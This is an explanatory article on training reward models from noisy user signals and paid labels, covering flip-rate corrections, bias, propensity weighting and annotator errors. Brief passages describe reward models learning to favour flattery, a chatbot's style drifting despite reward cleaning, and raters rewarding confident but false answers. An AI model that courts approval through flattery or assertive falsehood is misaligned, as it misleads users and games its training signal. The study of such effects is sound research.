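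| | Business signals | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Per item | Almost nothing, once the system exists | $0.63 to $75 per usable label |
| Per experiment | 1.6 million prompts per version for a 10% change in hearts; three weeks for retention | About 780 comparisons, or $3,700, to detect a 55% preference |
| Per mistake | 16,000 bad answers to users in one test; planted claims in the model; at worst, deletion of the data and the model | A wasted weekly batch, about $83,000 of a $500,000 contract |

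## Random noise: how many signals are worth one label

A signal that costs six cents is good value only if it carries enough information about what people prefer. The simplest way to compare it with a paid label is to assume that random noise is the only fault in both. Each source then has a fixed flip rate ε, the probability that a record reverses the true preference, regardless of what the responses contain.

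### The exchange rate

Suppose that a share p of people prefer response A to response B. A record can favour A for two reasons. Either the person prefers A and the record is right, which has probability p(1 − ε), or the person prefers B and the record is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)ε. Adding the two gives the share of records that favour A:

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If 70% of people prefer A and ε is 25%, then 60% of the records favour A. Anyone who knows the flip rate can work backwards to the true share:

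p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Noise pulls the recorded share towards 50%, but as long as ε is below 50% it doesn't change which response is ahead.

The correction undoes this pull but enlarges chance errors. At a flip rate of 25% it divides by 0.5, so a sample in which 62% of records favour A, instead of 60%, gives an estimate of 74% instead of 70%. Doubling the error quadruples the variance, which is the average squared error. Variance falls in proportion to the number of records, so a company needs four times as many records to make up for the noise. In general the variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², and n noisy records have an effective sample size of

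n · (1 − 2ε)²

| Flip rate | Records needed to match one error-free record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 49% | 2,500 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

These figures are exact when opinion is evenly divided. When nearly everyone agrees, noise increases the number of records needed by a larger factor, because error-free records would hardly vary. If 90% of people prefer A, it takes about nine records with a 25% flip rate, rather than four, to match one error-free record.

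About the same factor applies to training. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves under certain assumptions that training corrected for noise needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to guarantee the same result.

Losing much of the effective sample to noise can lower a reward model's accuracy less than the size of the loss suggests. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on deliberately corrupted labels. When half of the labels were arbitrary, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. An arbitrary label in a two-way choice is right half the time, so this corresponds to a flip rate of about 25%, which destroys three-quarters of the effective sample. When every label was arbitrary, accuracy was 53.2%, close to guessing.

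### An invented example

Suppose a company can either buy 2,000 labels with a flip rate of 25% or use a million free signals with a flip rate of 45%. The labels are worth 2,000 × 0.25 = 500 error-free records, and the signals are worth 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000. One label is worth 25 signals, but the company has 500 signals for every label, so on noise alone the signals are worth 20 times as much as the labels. For an evenly divided question, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with the signals and 2.2 with the labels.

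The exchange rate also determines the most a company should pay for a signal. If a trained annotator's label costs $4.69 and a signal is worth a twenty-fifth as much, signals are the better buy when they cost less than about 19 cents each. With fixed costs of $600,000 a year, a company would need 3.2 million signals a year to bring the cost down to that level. With only 100,000, it would pay $6 per signal, or $150 for the equivalent of one label.

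All of this depends heavily on the flip rate. If the signals are wrong 49% of the time rather than 45%, the million signals are worth only 400 error-free records, and the 2,000 labels are more useful. Nobody can tell a 45% flip rate from a 49% one using the signals alone.

### Correcting the loss

A reward model trained on noisy records without correction learns scores that are too close together. When 75% of people prefer A, a flip rate of 25% means that only 62.5% of records favour A, and the score gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.51. Larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion, for example from 2.20 to 0.85. The responses stay in the same order, but training on these scores changes the language model less, because the penalty for drifting stays the same while the differences in reward shrink.

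Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a general remedy. Let ℓ(y) be the ordinary loss for the recorded choice and ℓ(−y) the loss for the opposite choice. Training then minimises

[(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(−y)] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction makes up for the records that are probably wrong. With a gap of 1.10 and ε at 25%, the ordinary losses of 0.29 for a vote for A and 1.39 for a vote for B become −0.26 and 1.94. If the true preference is A, three-quarters of the records show A and a quarter show B, so the average corrected loss is 0.75 × (−0.26) + 0.25 × 1.94, or 0.29, the same as the loss from an error-free record. The same approach works when the two kinds of label have different flip rates, as long as the rates add up to less than one.

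The corrected loss can go below zero, and for a single record it keeps falling without limit as the score gap widens. Conflicting records on similar pairs normally limit the gap, but a model large enough to memorise its training data could keep widening it for each record separately, including the wrong ones. A developer therefore has to stop training early or limit the scores in some other way. The method also needs a value for ε, and when ε is close to 50%, a small error in that value has a large effect because the divisor is close to zero. If ε is really 45% and the true share is 60%, an analyst who assumes ε is 48% will calculate a share of 75%.

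### Label smoothing

An older technique, label smoothing, treats every record as only partly certain. It minimises

(1 − ε)ℓ(y) + εℓ(−y)

The formula looks similar, but the plus sign reverses the effect. Noise has already moved the recorded share towards 50%, and smoothing moves the prediction even closer to 50%. In the example above, noise cuts the gap from 1.10 to 0.51, and smoothing with ε at 25% then cuts it to 0.25.

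Smoothing can still help because it limits overconfidence. When a pair has only one record, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that label. With smoothing at 10%, the loss is lowest at a probability of 90%, which limits the damage from a mistaken label. A rough guess at ε is enough for this purpose.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods on an artificial task. They had a small language model, GPT-2 Large, continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs after flipping 40% of the preferences at random. Some runs used a separate reward model, and others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without one. The table gives the average reward at the end of training, where 1 is the most positive.

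| | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Ordinary loss, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| With a reward model | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Smoothing helped the reward model but made DPO worse. The corrected loss did best in both cases, and with DPO it matched training on clean data. By the exchange rate, though, the 10,000 flipped pairs were worth only about 400 clean ones. The task was evidently so easy that a few hundred good comparisons would have been enough, and the same noise may do more harm on harder tasks.

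They also trained on real comparisons that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. Nobody knew the flip rate, so they tried values from 10% to 40% and chose 10%, which gave the best predictions of held-out labels. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for smoothing.

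Choosing ε this way is reasonable if the flips are random, since errors in the held-out labels then lower every candidate's accuracy without changing their ranking. It fails if the errors depend on the content. The held-out labels then contain the same pattern of errors as the training labels, and the model that best reproduces that pattern scores highest.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) repeats the test on Anthropic's data with a newer model, Qwen-3-1.7B, and 40% artificial flips. With GPT-5 as judge, the model trained with ordinary DPO beat the starting model 62% of the time, and the model trained with a corrected loss beat it 71% of the time. When three people judged 100 examples, the figures were 62.6% and 67.6%, so the gain was about half as large and could be due to chance. The artificial flips were added to any errors already in the data,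 so if 10% of Anthropic's labels were wrong to begin with, 42% were wrong in this test.

### Filtering suspect records

Correction leaves wrong records in the data and adjusts for them on average. Finding and removing them would be far better. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, correction makes the set worth 360 error-free labels, while a perfect filter would leave 800. Even a mediocre filter that removes 200 labels, only half of them wrong, would leave 800 labels with a flip rate of 12.5%, worth 450 error-free ones.

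It is hard to know which records to distrust. One approach scores each pair with an existing reward model and drops the pair unless the recorded winner outscores the loser by a large enough margin. *PORT* (2026) warns that this introduces the reward model's own errors, requires extra computing, and can discard a whole pair when only part of a response is at fault. The filter is also likely to remove close comparisons first, although a reward model can often learn the most from them.

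Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, look instead for labels that clash with those of similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, works on individual responses with a good or bad label, rather than on pairs, and repeats four steps:

1. A language model that stays fixed converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
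2. The method calculates a cost for matching each recorded label with each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is high if the texts differ or if the label and the prediction disagree.
3. An optimal transport algorithm, which finds the cheapest overall matching between two sets, matches only a chosen fraction of the records. The most expensive ones stay unmatched.
4. The reward model trains on the matched records alone.

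The fraction to keep should be about 1 − ε, so this method too needs an estimate of the flip rate, ε. It also assumes that similar responses should have similar labels. If users make the same mistake about a group of similar responses, the wrong labels will be consistent with one another and a correct label will look suspicious. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if the noise resembles a genuine pattern.

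For their tests, they flipped 20% of the training labels in three public datasets and left the test labels unchanged. They measured R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the reward model explains. Compared with ordinary training, R² rose from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The gains were smaller in a language model trained with the reward model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to extract harmful content. With 2,000 test prompts, that difference could be due to chance. On a harder test of toxicity, the share rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

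### Averaging many reactions

When many people react to the same item, a company can go with the majority reaction without knowing ε, as long as it knows that ε is below 50% and that the errors are independent. Three labels with a flip rate of 25% give the wrong majority about 16% of the time. With a flip rate of 45%, it takes about 100 reactions to match that error rate and about 270 to lower it to 5%.

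A platform can average clicks on one headline over thousands of views, but a chatbot usually writes each response for one person. Its developer has to average across similar responses, which a reward model does when it learns from many conversations. To score a new social media post, Krishnan and Evans instead multiplied each old post's success by its similarity to the new one and took the highest result, because they wanted to reward resemblance to the best posts. But when outcomes are noisy, the highest score is especially likely to be partly due to luck, so an old post that spread widely by chance can set the reward for every new post that resembles it.

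Averaging also fails to remove errors that reactions share. If the errors in any two reactions have a correlation of 0.05, for example because everyone saw the same misleading preview, a million reactions are worth no more than 20 independent ones.

### When the flip rate is unknown or varies

Most of these results come from noise that researchers added. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls flipping a fixed proportion of randomly chosen pairs a standard protocol. Christiano and colleagues assumed a fixed error rate of 10% in 2017, when the modern method began, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). Metz and colleagues instead simulated errors by adding noise to the underlying scores before comparing them, so most flips fell on pairs with similar scores. These errors are closer to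 the ones people make, and they do less harm because preferences between such responses are nearly even anyway.

Researchers know ε when they flip labels artificially, but with real data they have to estimate it, and estimates can differ enormously. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, which looks for labels that contradict a trained model's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer but 39% in Anthropic's data, for which Chowdhury and colleagues had found that an ε of 10% worked best. At a flip rate of 10%, 1.6 labels are worth one error-free label, while at 39% it takes about 21. Part of the gap may arise because Cleanlab examines responses one at a time, so it can flag a correct label when the response that won the comparison is still poor.

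If 60% of the records favour A, the true share could be 60% with no errors, 70% with a flip rate of 25%, or 100% with a flip rate of 40%. A million more records would measure the 60% more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct.

The flip rate can also vary between items. People rarely disagree about whether an assistant moved a meeting to the right time, but they often disagree about whether a reply should offer practical help or sympathy. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They made the probability of a flip depend on the response, kept 5% of the training labels clean, and used those to estimate a flip rate for each response. The table gives R² on clean test labels. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

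| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM filter | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Corrected loss, a flip rate for each response | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A single flip rate recovered only part of the loss, and the filter did better even though it used no clean labels. The noise was still artificial, because a reward model's scores determined which labels were likely to flip.

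Correcting for the wrong kind of noise can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A, but 60% of the records for this type of response are wrong. Then only 44% of the records favour A. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% everywhere will correct this to 40%, further from the true 80%. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar failure in training. When flips depended on response length and affected 20% or more of the pairs, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy preferences, did worse than ordinary DPO. Systematic errors like these are a form of bias, which the exchange rate doesn't account for.

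### Tests with real noise

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) corrected for a judge model's own errors rather than errors added for the experiment. They trained an AI agent to carry out tasks on a computer, and the judge decided from the final screenshot whether the agent had succeeded. To measure the judge's error rates, they kept a third of their 7,560 tasks out of training and labelled them with the true outcome. The corrected reward counts a verdict of success as 1 and a verdict of failure as 0, subtracts the rate of false successes, and divides by one minus the sum of both error rates. If the judge mistakes 10% of failures for successes and 20% of successes for failures, a verdict of success gets a reward of 1.29 and a verdict of failure gets −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for a real success and 0 for a real failure.

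Across three benchmarks, agents trained on the corrected reward had an average task completion rate 5.1 percentage points higher than agents trained on the raw verdicts. This gain is a little puzzling because, for each operating system, the correction subtracts the same number from every verdict and multiplies the result by the same factor, so it hardly changes which behaviour earns the most reward on average. The correction probably helps by changing how training proceeds, for instance by giving failures a small penalty instead of nothing.

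Real data also shows how much the number of signals worth one label depends on which labels are taken as the truth. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes about 155,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. A Gemini model labelled the same pairs and agreed with the human votes 68% of the time. One experiment compares 45,000 human labels with 110,000 of Gemini's. If the human votes are always right, Gemini's flip rate is 32%, and its 110,000 labels are worth only about 14,000 human ones.

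But the voters make mistakes too. Suppose their flip rate is 16%, which fits the agreement among InstructGPT's annotators, and their errors are independent of Gemini's. Then some of the disagreements come from the voters' errors, and the estimate of Gemini's flip rate falls to 23%. Gemini's 110,000 labels are now worth about 32,000 error-free ones, compared with 20,000 for the 45,000 human votes, so the cheaper source is the better one.

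## Bias: errors that more data does not remove

The exchange rate between signals and labels assumes that errors are equally common in both directions. When they lean one way, the expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

bias² + variance / n

Here, the variance is that of a single record after any correction for noise, and n is the number of records. Adding records shrinks the variance term but leaves the bias term unchanged. With business signals, bias can cause more error than chance after only a few hundred records.

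### The invented example, with bias

In the invented example, a million signals with a flip rate of 45% were worth 20 times as much as 2,000 labels with a flip rate of 25%. Suppose that response A flatters the user, response B does not, and flattery makes people more likely to react well to an answer they don't prefer. Among users who prefer B, 47% leave a record that favours A, and among those who prefer A, 43% leave a record that favours B. The analyst knows only that signals are wrong about 45% of the time and uses that figure for both groups.

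If a share p of users prefer A, the share of records that favour A is

0.57p + 0.47(1 − p) = 0.47 + 0.10p

The analyst subtracts 0.45, divides by 0.10 and gets p + 0.20, which is 20 percentage points too high. If the true share is 45%, the estimate is 65%, with a standard error of half a percentage point. The company concludes that most of its users prefer the flattering answer, although most prefer the plainer one. Nothing in the data contradicts this conclusion, because 51.5% of the records favour A, the same share as if 65% of users preferred A and the errors were symmetrical.

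Twenty-five unbiased labels would be as accurate as the million signals. At a flip rate of 25%, their standard error is 20 points, and they cost about $117 at the trained annotator's price. With the first 625 signals, bias and chance each contribute an error of 20 points, for a typical error of 28 points. The other 999,375 signals only reduce that to 20 points.

Paid labels can have the same fault. Suppose annotators wrongly favour A 27% of the time and wrongly favour B 23% of the time, while the analyst assumes 25% for both. The two rates are four points apart, as they were for the signals, but the correction now divides by 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the estimate is only 4 points too high. A true 45% preference for A is estimated as 49%. B is still ahead, but with 2,000 labels the standard error is 2.2 points, so sampling error would put A ahead about a third of the time.

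If labels flip towards A at rate ε + d and away from A at rate ε − d, correcting for a flip rate of ε leaves a bias of d / (1 − 2ε), which grows as ε approaches 50%. A two-point error in the flip rates biases the corrected estimate by 4 points when ε is 25%, 20 points when it is 45% and 100 points when it is 49%.

The bias also carries over into training. With the true share of 45%, A should score 0.20 lower than B, but with the estimate of 65% it scores 0.62 higher. Under the ideal solution with β at 0.1, the odds of the flattering answer therefore grow almost 500-fold, when they should fall to about a seventh of their starting value.

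### When users choose whether to rate

Bias can arise even if every record is accurate, because users decide whether to leave one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error that results:

sample average − population average = ρ · √((1 − f) / f) · σ

Here f is the share of the population that responds, σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between responding and holding a particular opinion, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to respond, as long as their answers are true.

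A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of about σ²/n. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's error gives the effective sample size:

f / (1 − f) · 1 / ρ²

Suppose that users rate one conversation in a thousand and that the correlation between rating a conversation and being satisfied with it is 0.005. The effective sample size is then about 40, however many conversations there are. A random sample of about 40 ratings would be as informative as 100,000 of these ratings from 100 million conversations, or a million from a billion.

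A correlation of 0.005 is substantial when ratings are this rare. If half of all conversations satisfy the user, it means that satisfied users rate about 116 conversations in 100,000 and dissatisfied users about 84, so satisfied users supply 58% of the ratings instead of 50%. Persuading both groups to rate twice as often doesn't help by itself, because the correlation rises too and the effective sample size stays at about 40. The company has to narrow the relative difference between the groups' rating rates.

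Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In a tied race, an estimate from those 2.3 million people would be off by about 76 standard errors, as usually calculated.

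*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) explains, in an analysis of a 2024 election poll, how this bias grows relative to the standard error. If the response rate and the correlation between responding and the answer stay the same, the number of standard errors between the estimate and the truth grows with the square root of the sample size. Four times as much data therefore doubles that number. Random sampling avoids the problem because it makes the correlation smaller as the population gets larger.

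For example, a survey in India with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated the share of adults who had received a first vaccine dose by an average of 37%, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. A survey of about 2,700 people, designed to be representative, was off by 14%. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) concludes from American data that spending on sample quality reduces error more efficiently than spending on sample size, although 1,000 responses may be too few to estimate each of the 50 states separately.

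A company cannot calculate the correlation from its ratings, because they come only from users who chose to respond. Meng could calculate it because an election produces an official count. There is no official count of satisfied users, so a company would have to ask a random sample of users.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the research on vaccine surveys, objects that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. The correlation covers only who responds, not whether they answer truthfully. It also doesn't show whether a survey can track a trend. A survey whose estimates are too high by the same amount every week still measures the change from week to week correctly.

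For the same reason, an A/B test can give the right answer with a biased signal, provided the bias is the same for both versions. In the invented example, if a new model raises the true preference for its style from 45% to 50%, the estimate rises from 65% to 70%, so the measured gain of 5 points is correct. But if the new model only flatters more, and the flip rates move from 47% and 43% to 48% and 42%, the estimate rises by 10 points even though users' preferences have not changed.

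### Biases in Meta's signals

For *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta trained models to predict five reactions to a chatbot's message: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. In a small study, the models for continuing and for thumbs-up largely agreed with the reward model trained on paid labels about which version of the chatbot was better. Even so, *CharacterFlywheel* lists four biases that made such models unsuitable as a direct reward:

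- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it later, to the final answer. A model trained on thumbs-up therefore prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Many thumbs-up, like the hearts that Han and colleagues studied, go to warm farewells. The model learns to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the quality of the response.
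- A user who is already in a good mood reacts well to the next message too. The model gives too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the message it is supposed to score.

How much damage these biases do depends on how a developer uses the scores. If the developer compares only responses to the same prompt, the use and the earlier mood are the same for every response, so most of their effect cancels out. Such comparisons do not remove biases between different kinds of response, such as a clarifying question and a full answer, or a warm farewell and a reply that keeps to the subject.

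Comparing scores across prompts is risky even with paid labels. When Meta looked for difficult prompts by lowest average preference-model score, role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times too often because long conversations tended to get lower scores. Meta switched to prompts whose candidate responses had widely differing scores.

Meta kept the signal models out of reinforcement learning but used two of them, which predict whether a user will continue the conversation and whether they will give a thumbs-up, in a milder step called rejection sampling. A model writes several responses to a prompt, reward models rank them, and the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the best one if its score is high enough. The two signal models provided additional scores for the ranking. Rejection sampling limits how far a bias can push the chatbot, because the bias can only affect the choice among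 responses a model has already written.

Removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the chatbot. In one experiment, Meta deleted all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the reward could not favour them. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. Meta attributes the rise to the chatbot imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so Meta now cleans the training prompts as well.

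### Weighting by propensity

If a company knows the propensity for each kind of response, it can correct selection bias by weighting each record by 1/propensity. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 factual answers, of which 600 satisfy the user, and 1,000 conversational replies, of which 800 do. Satisfied users copy half of the factual answers but only 5% of the conversational replies, so the company sees 300 copied answers and 40 copied replies. Counting each copied answer twice and each copied reply 20 times recovers the true totals of 600 and 800.

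A reward model also needs examples of bad responses, but a reply that wasn't copied may still be good. The same weights correct for this. At a propensity of 5%, each copied reply counts as 20 good responses and minus 19 bad ones, while each uncopied reply counts as one bad response. The minus 19 offsets the 19 good replies that, on average, went uncopied for each one copied and were counted as bad. The 40 copied and 960 uncopied replies then add up to the correct totals of 800 good responses and 200 bad ones.

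But large weights increase random error. The estimate of 800 has a standard error of about 120, compared with 24 for the estimate of 600. By the usual formula for weighted data, the 340 copies contain only as much information as 114 equally weighted ones. Even 114 is optimistic because, according to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), the formula counts only the extra variance from unequal weights and ignores any remaining selection bias.

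*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) used this kind of weighting to train search engines on clicks. People click on the top results partly because they look there first. In the basic model, a user clicks on a result if they look at it and find it relevant, and the chance of looking depends only on the result's position. With the weighting, a click on a result that one user in ten looks at counts as ten clicks.

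The weighting is unbiased under two conditions. Every relevant result must have some chance of a click, because weighting cannot recover clicks that never happen. The propensity must also depend only on things the company can observe. Joachims and colleagues proved that random clicks on irrelevant results do not change which ranking is best, provided that people who look at a result are more likely to click it if it is relevant.

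In their simulations, the chance that a user looked at a result was one divided by its position, and about a third of all clicks were on irrelevant results. A model trained on raw clicks hardly improved with more data, because most of its error came from bias. A model trained on weighted clicks kept improving and performed nearly as well as one trained on complete expert ratings. When there were few clicks, however, raw clicks gave better results, because a handful of heavily weighted clicks can distort the model. Capping the weights reduced this problem but added a little bias.

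Joachims and colleagues measured propensities on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21 positions. If the same article gets 100 clicks at the top and 20 in fifth place, for equal numbers of searches, the propensity in fifth place is 20% of the propensity at the top. They then trained two ranking models on 21 days of clicks and compared them by mixing their results in one list. The model trained on weighted clicks won 95 comparisons against the one trained on raw clicks, lost 60 and tied 102.

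The weights don't have to be exact, but it is safer to guess a small propensity too high than too low. In the chatbot example, guessing 10% instead of 5% for conversational replies gives an estimate of 400 satisfied users, which is wrong but closer to the truth than the raw count of 40 copies. Guessing 2.5% gives an estimate of 1,600, which is impossible because there are only 1,000 users.

A chatbot company would have trouble running the swap experiment because it cannot show the same reply as both a factual answer and casual conversation, the way a search engine can show the same article in two positions. The company could randomly vary the size of the copy button to measure how much the button's size affects copying. But that would not show whether users copy fewer conversational replies because they like them less or because they have no reason to copy them.

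### Estimating propensity and satisfaction together

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, tries to learn propensity and satisfaction from the same records. It assumes that a user copies a response only if they are satisfied and also "active", meaning inclined to copy a response of that kind if it is good. This gives four groups, and only one of them leaves a record:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
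| Satisfied | Copy | No copy |
| Dissatisfied | No copy | No copy |

Two small neural networks read the same prompt and response, after a larger language model has converted them into numbers. One network estimates the probability that the user is satisfied and the other the probability that the user is active. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. For each response without a copy, the method uses the two current estimates to calculate how likely the user is to belong to each of the three groups that leave no record. A response with a copy always belongs to the satisfied and active group.
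2. It treats these probabilities as if they were labels and adjusts both networks to fit them better.

For example, suppose the current estimates are that 60% of users are satisfied with a response and 50% are active. Out of 100 users, 30 copy the response, 30 are satisfied but passive, and 40 are dissatisfied. The satisfied users make up 30 of the 70 who don't copy, so the method treats an uncopied response as 43% good, while the naive method treats it as 0% good. If only 5% of users were active, as might be true of conversation, the method's figure would be 59%, and the missing copy would be almost no evidence against the response.

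Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known ratings. The table gives R² on unaltered test ratings. Most of the rival methods allow that some responses without a record may be good, but they don't estimate a separate propensity for each response.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive method | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Propensity weighting, with unrecorded responses as bad | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
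| Best rival method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM was best on all three datasets, but the next-best method achieved more than four-fifths of its gain over the naive method. Most of the improvement apparently comes from allowing for the possibility that a response with no recorded feedback is still good. Weighting alone barely helped, and it made the result worse on HelpSteer.

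The better reward model also improved training. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with the naive reward gave safe answers to 83.8% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. Training with ImplicitRM raised this to 92.6%, compared with 90.6% for the best competing method.

### How far "unbiased" holds

Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The proof therefore assumes the correct probability that a silent user was satisfied, which is most of what the method is supposed to find out.

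The records alone don't determine these probabilities. Suppose that users copy 20% of a certain kind of response. It may be that 80% of users are satisfied and 25% of those copy it, or that 25% are satisfied and 80% of those copy it. Both explanations predict the same records. If the alternating procedure starts from either explanation, it stays there. If it starts at 50% for both satisfaction and activity, it ends at about 45% for both, because 45% of 45% is roughly 20%.

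The method also has no built-in way of identifying which network represents satisfaction. Both networks have the same structure and take the same text as input, and the model multiplies their outputs, so swapping the networks leaves every predicted copy rate unchanged.

Search engines have a similar problem when they estimate relevance and position effects from the same clicks. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses two-tower models, which are common in industry. One network, or tower, estimates how relevant a result is, and the other estimates how much its position affects clicks. The model adds the two outputs and converts the sum into a click probability with the logistic function. If each document always appears in the same position, raising the estimated relevance of everything in second place and lowering that position's effect by the same amount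 leaves the predicted clicks unchanged.

Swapping documents between positions removes this ambiguity. Swaps don't have to cover every pair of positions, as long as a chain of shared documents connects all the positions. Without swaps, a company can get an approximate answer if similar documents appear in different positions and the model gives similar scores to similar documents.

Even then, the model has to describe users' behaviour correctly. Hager and colleagues found that when it doesn't, the system that produced the original ranking can amplify the bias, particularly if the model's errors correlate with document position. This may help explain why two-tower models sometimes get worse when they learn from clicks on a better search engine's results.

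ImplicitRM learned something useful in its tests, but the feedback was simulated. Wang and colleagues divided responses into good and bad at the median rating, then hid the records of some good responses at random, so every good response in a dataset had the same chance of leaving a record. The tests show that the method can handle missing records, but they hardly test whether it can correct for differences in that chance between, say, factual answers and conversation.

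A wrong split between satisfaction and activity can score well in such a test. Suppose that half of all responses are good, the text shows perfectly which ones, and users copy half of the good ones and none of the bad ones. The naive method gives good responses a score of 50% and bad ones 0%, for an R² of 0.50. If the two networks share the copy rate equally, each gives good responses 71%, since 71% of 71% is about 50%. R² then rises to 0.83, although the correct figures are 100% for satisfaction and 50% for activity. The equal split scores well here because every good response is equally likely to be copied. If that likelihood varied, the same split would score a kind of conversation that users like but seldom copy below a mediocre kind of factual answer that they often copy.

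When Wang and colleagues froze the propensity network, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They interpret this as evidence that propensities varied between responses. But R² may have fallen because the frozen network had the wrong value for all of them.

Real signals can also be much rarer than the simulated ones. The lowest propensity in the tests was 10%, whereas users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on 0.1% of messages. ImplicitRM also treats every copy as a sign of satisfaction, even when someone copies a wrong answer to complain about it. Wang and colleagues leave mistaken clicks and other noisy positive signals to future research.

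Separating satisfaction from propensity requires information or assumptions from outside the records. For instance, if a company is confident that its best factual answers satisfy nearly everyone, and users copy 50% of them, it can estimate the propensity for factual answers at about 50%. It can do the same for conversation if it has a similar reference point. It can also ask a small random sample of users whether they were satisfied.

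An experiment on real data shows what can go wrong without such a reference point. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) tried to infer satisfaction from clicks, likes and dislikes without telling the system what each signal meant. They note that this is impossible without assumptions about how feedback relates to satisfaction, so they assumed that each user expresses the same feeling in the same way whatever the content, and that strong feelings are rare. Under these assumptions, a reaction that depends heavily on what the user saw indicates a strong feeling.

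The first version recognised only two states, satisfied and not satisfied, so it treated every strong feeling as satisfaction. On data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, it increased dislikes by 34% compared with the existing system (95% confidence interval 14% to 56%), and likes fell by about 5%. Maghakian and colleagues then added a third state for dissatisfaction and told the system that a dislike is definitely negative. Clicks rose by about 7% and likes by about 3%, though both gains could be due to chance, and there was no longer a clear increase in dislikes.

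## Where paid annotators go wrong

A sample of paid labels is the obvious reference point for correcting a business signal, but annotators have biases of their own. A reward model learns the biases they share as readily as it learns real preferences.

### Confidence and agreement

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured what annotators reward. They had crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and needless refusals. A different group of annotators gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing a request lowered the overall score most. False statements lowered it much less, so a single overall score can hide them.

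In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models answer either assertively or hesitantly, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in the assertive answers. They thought the hesitant answers contained more false statements than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Overall scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more assured.

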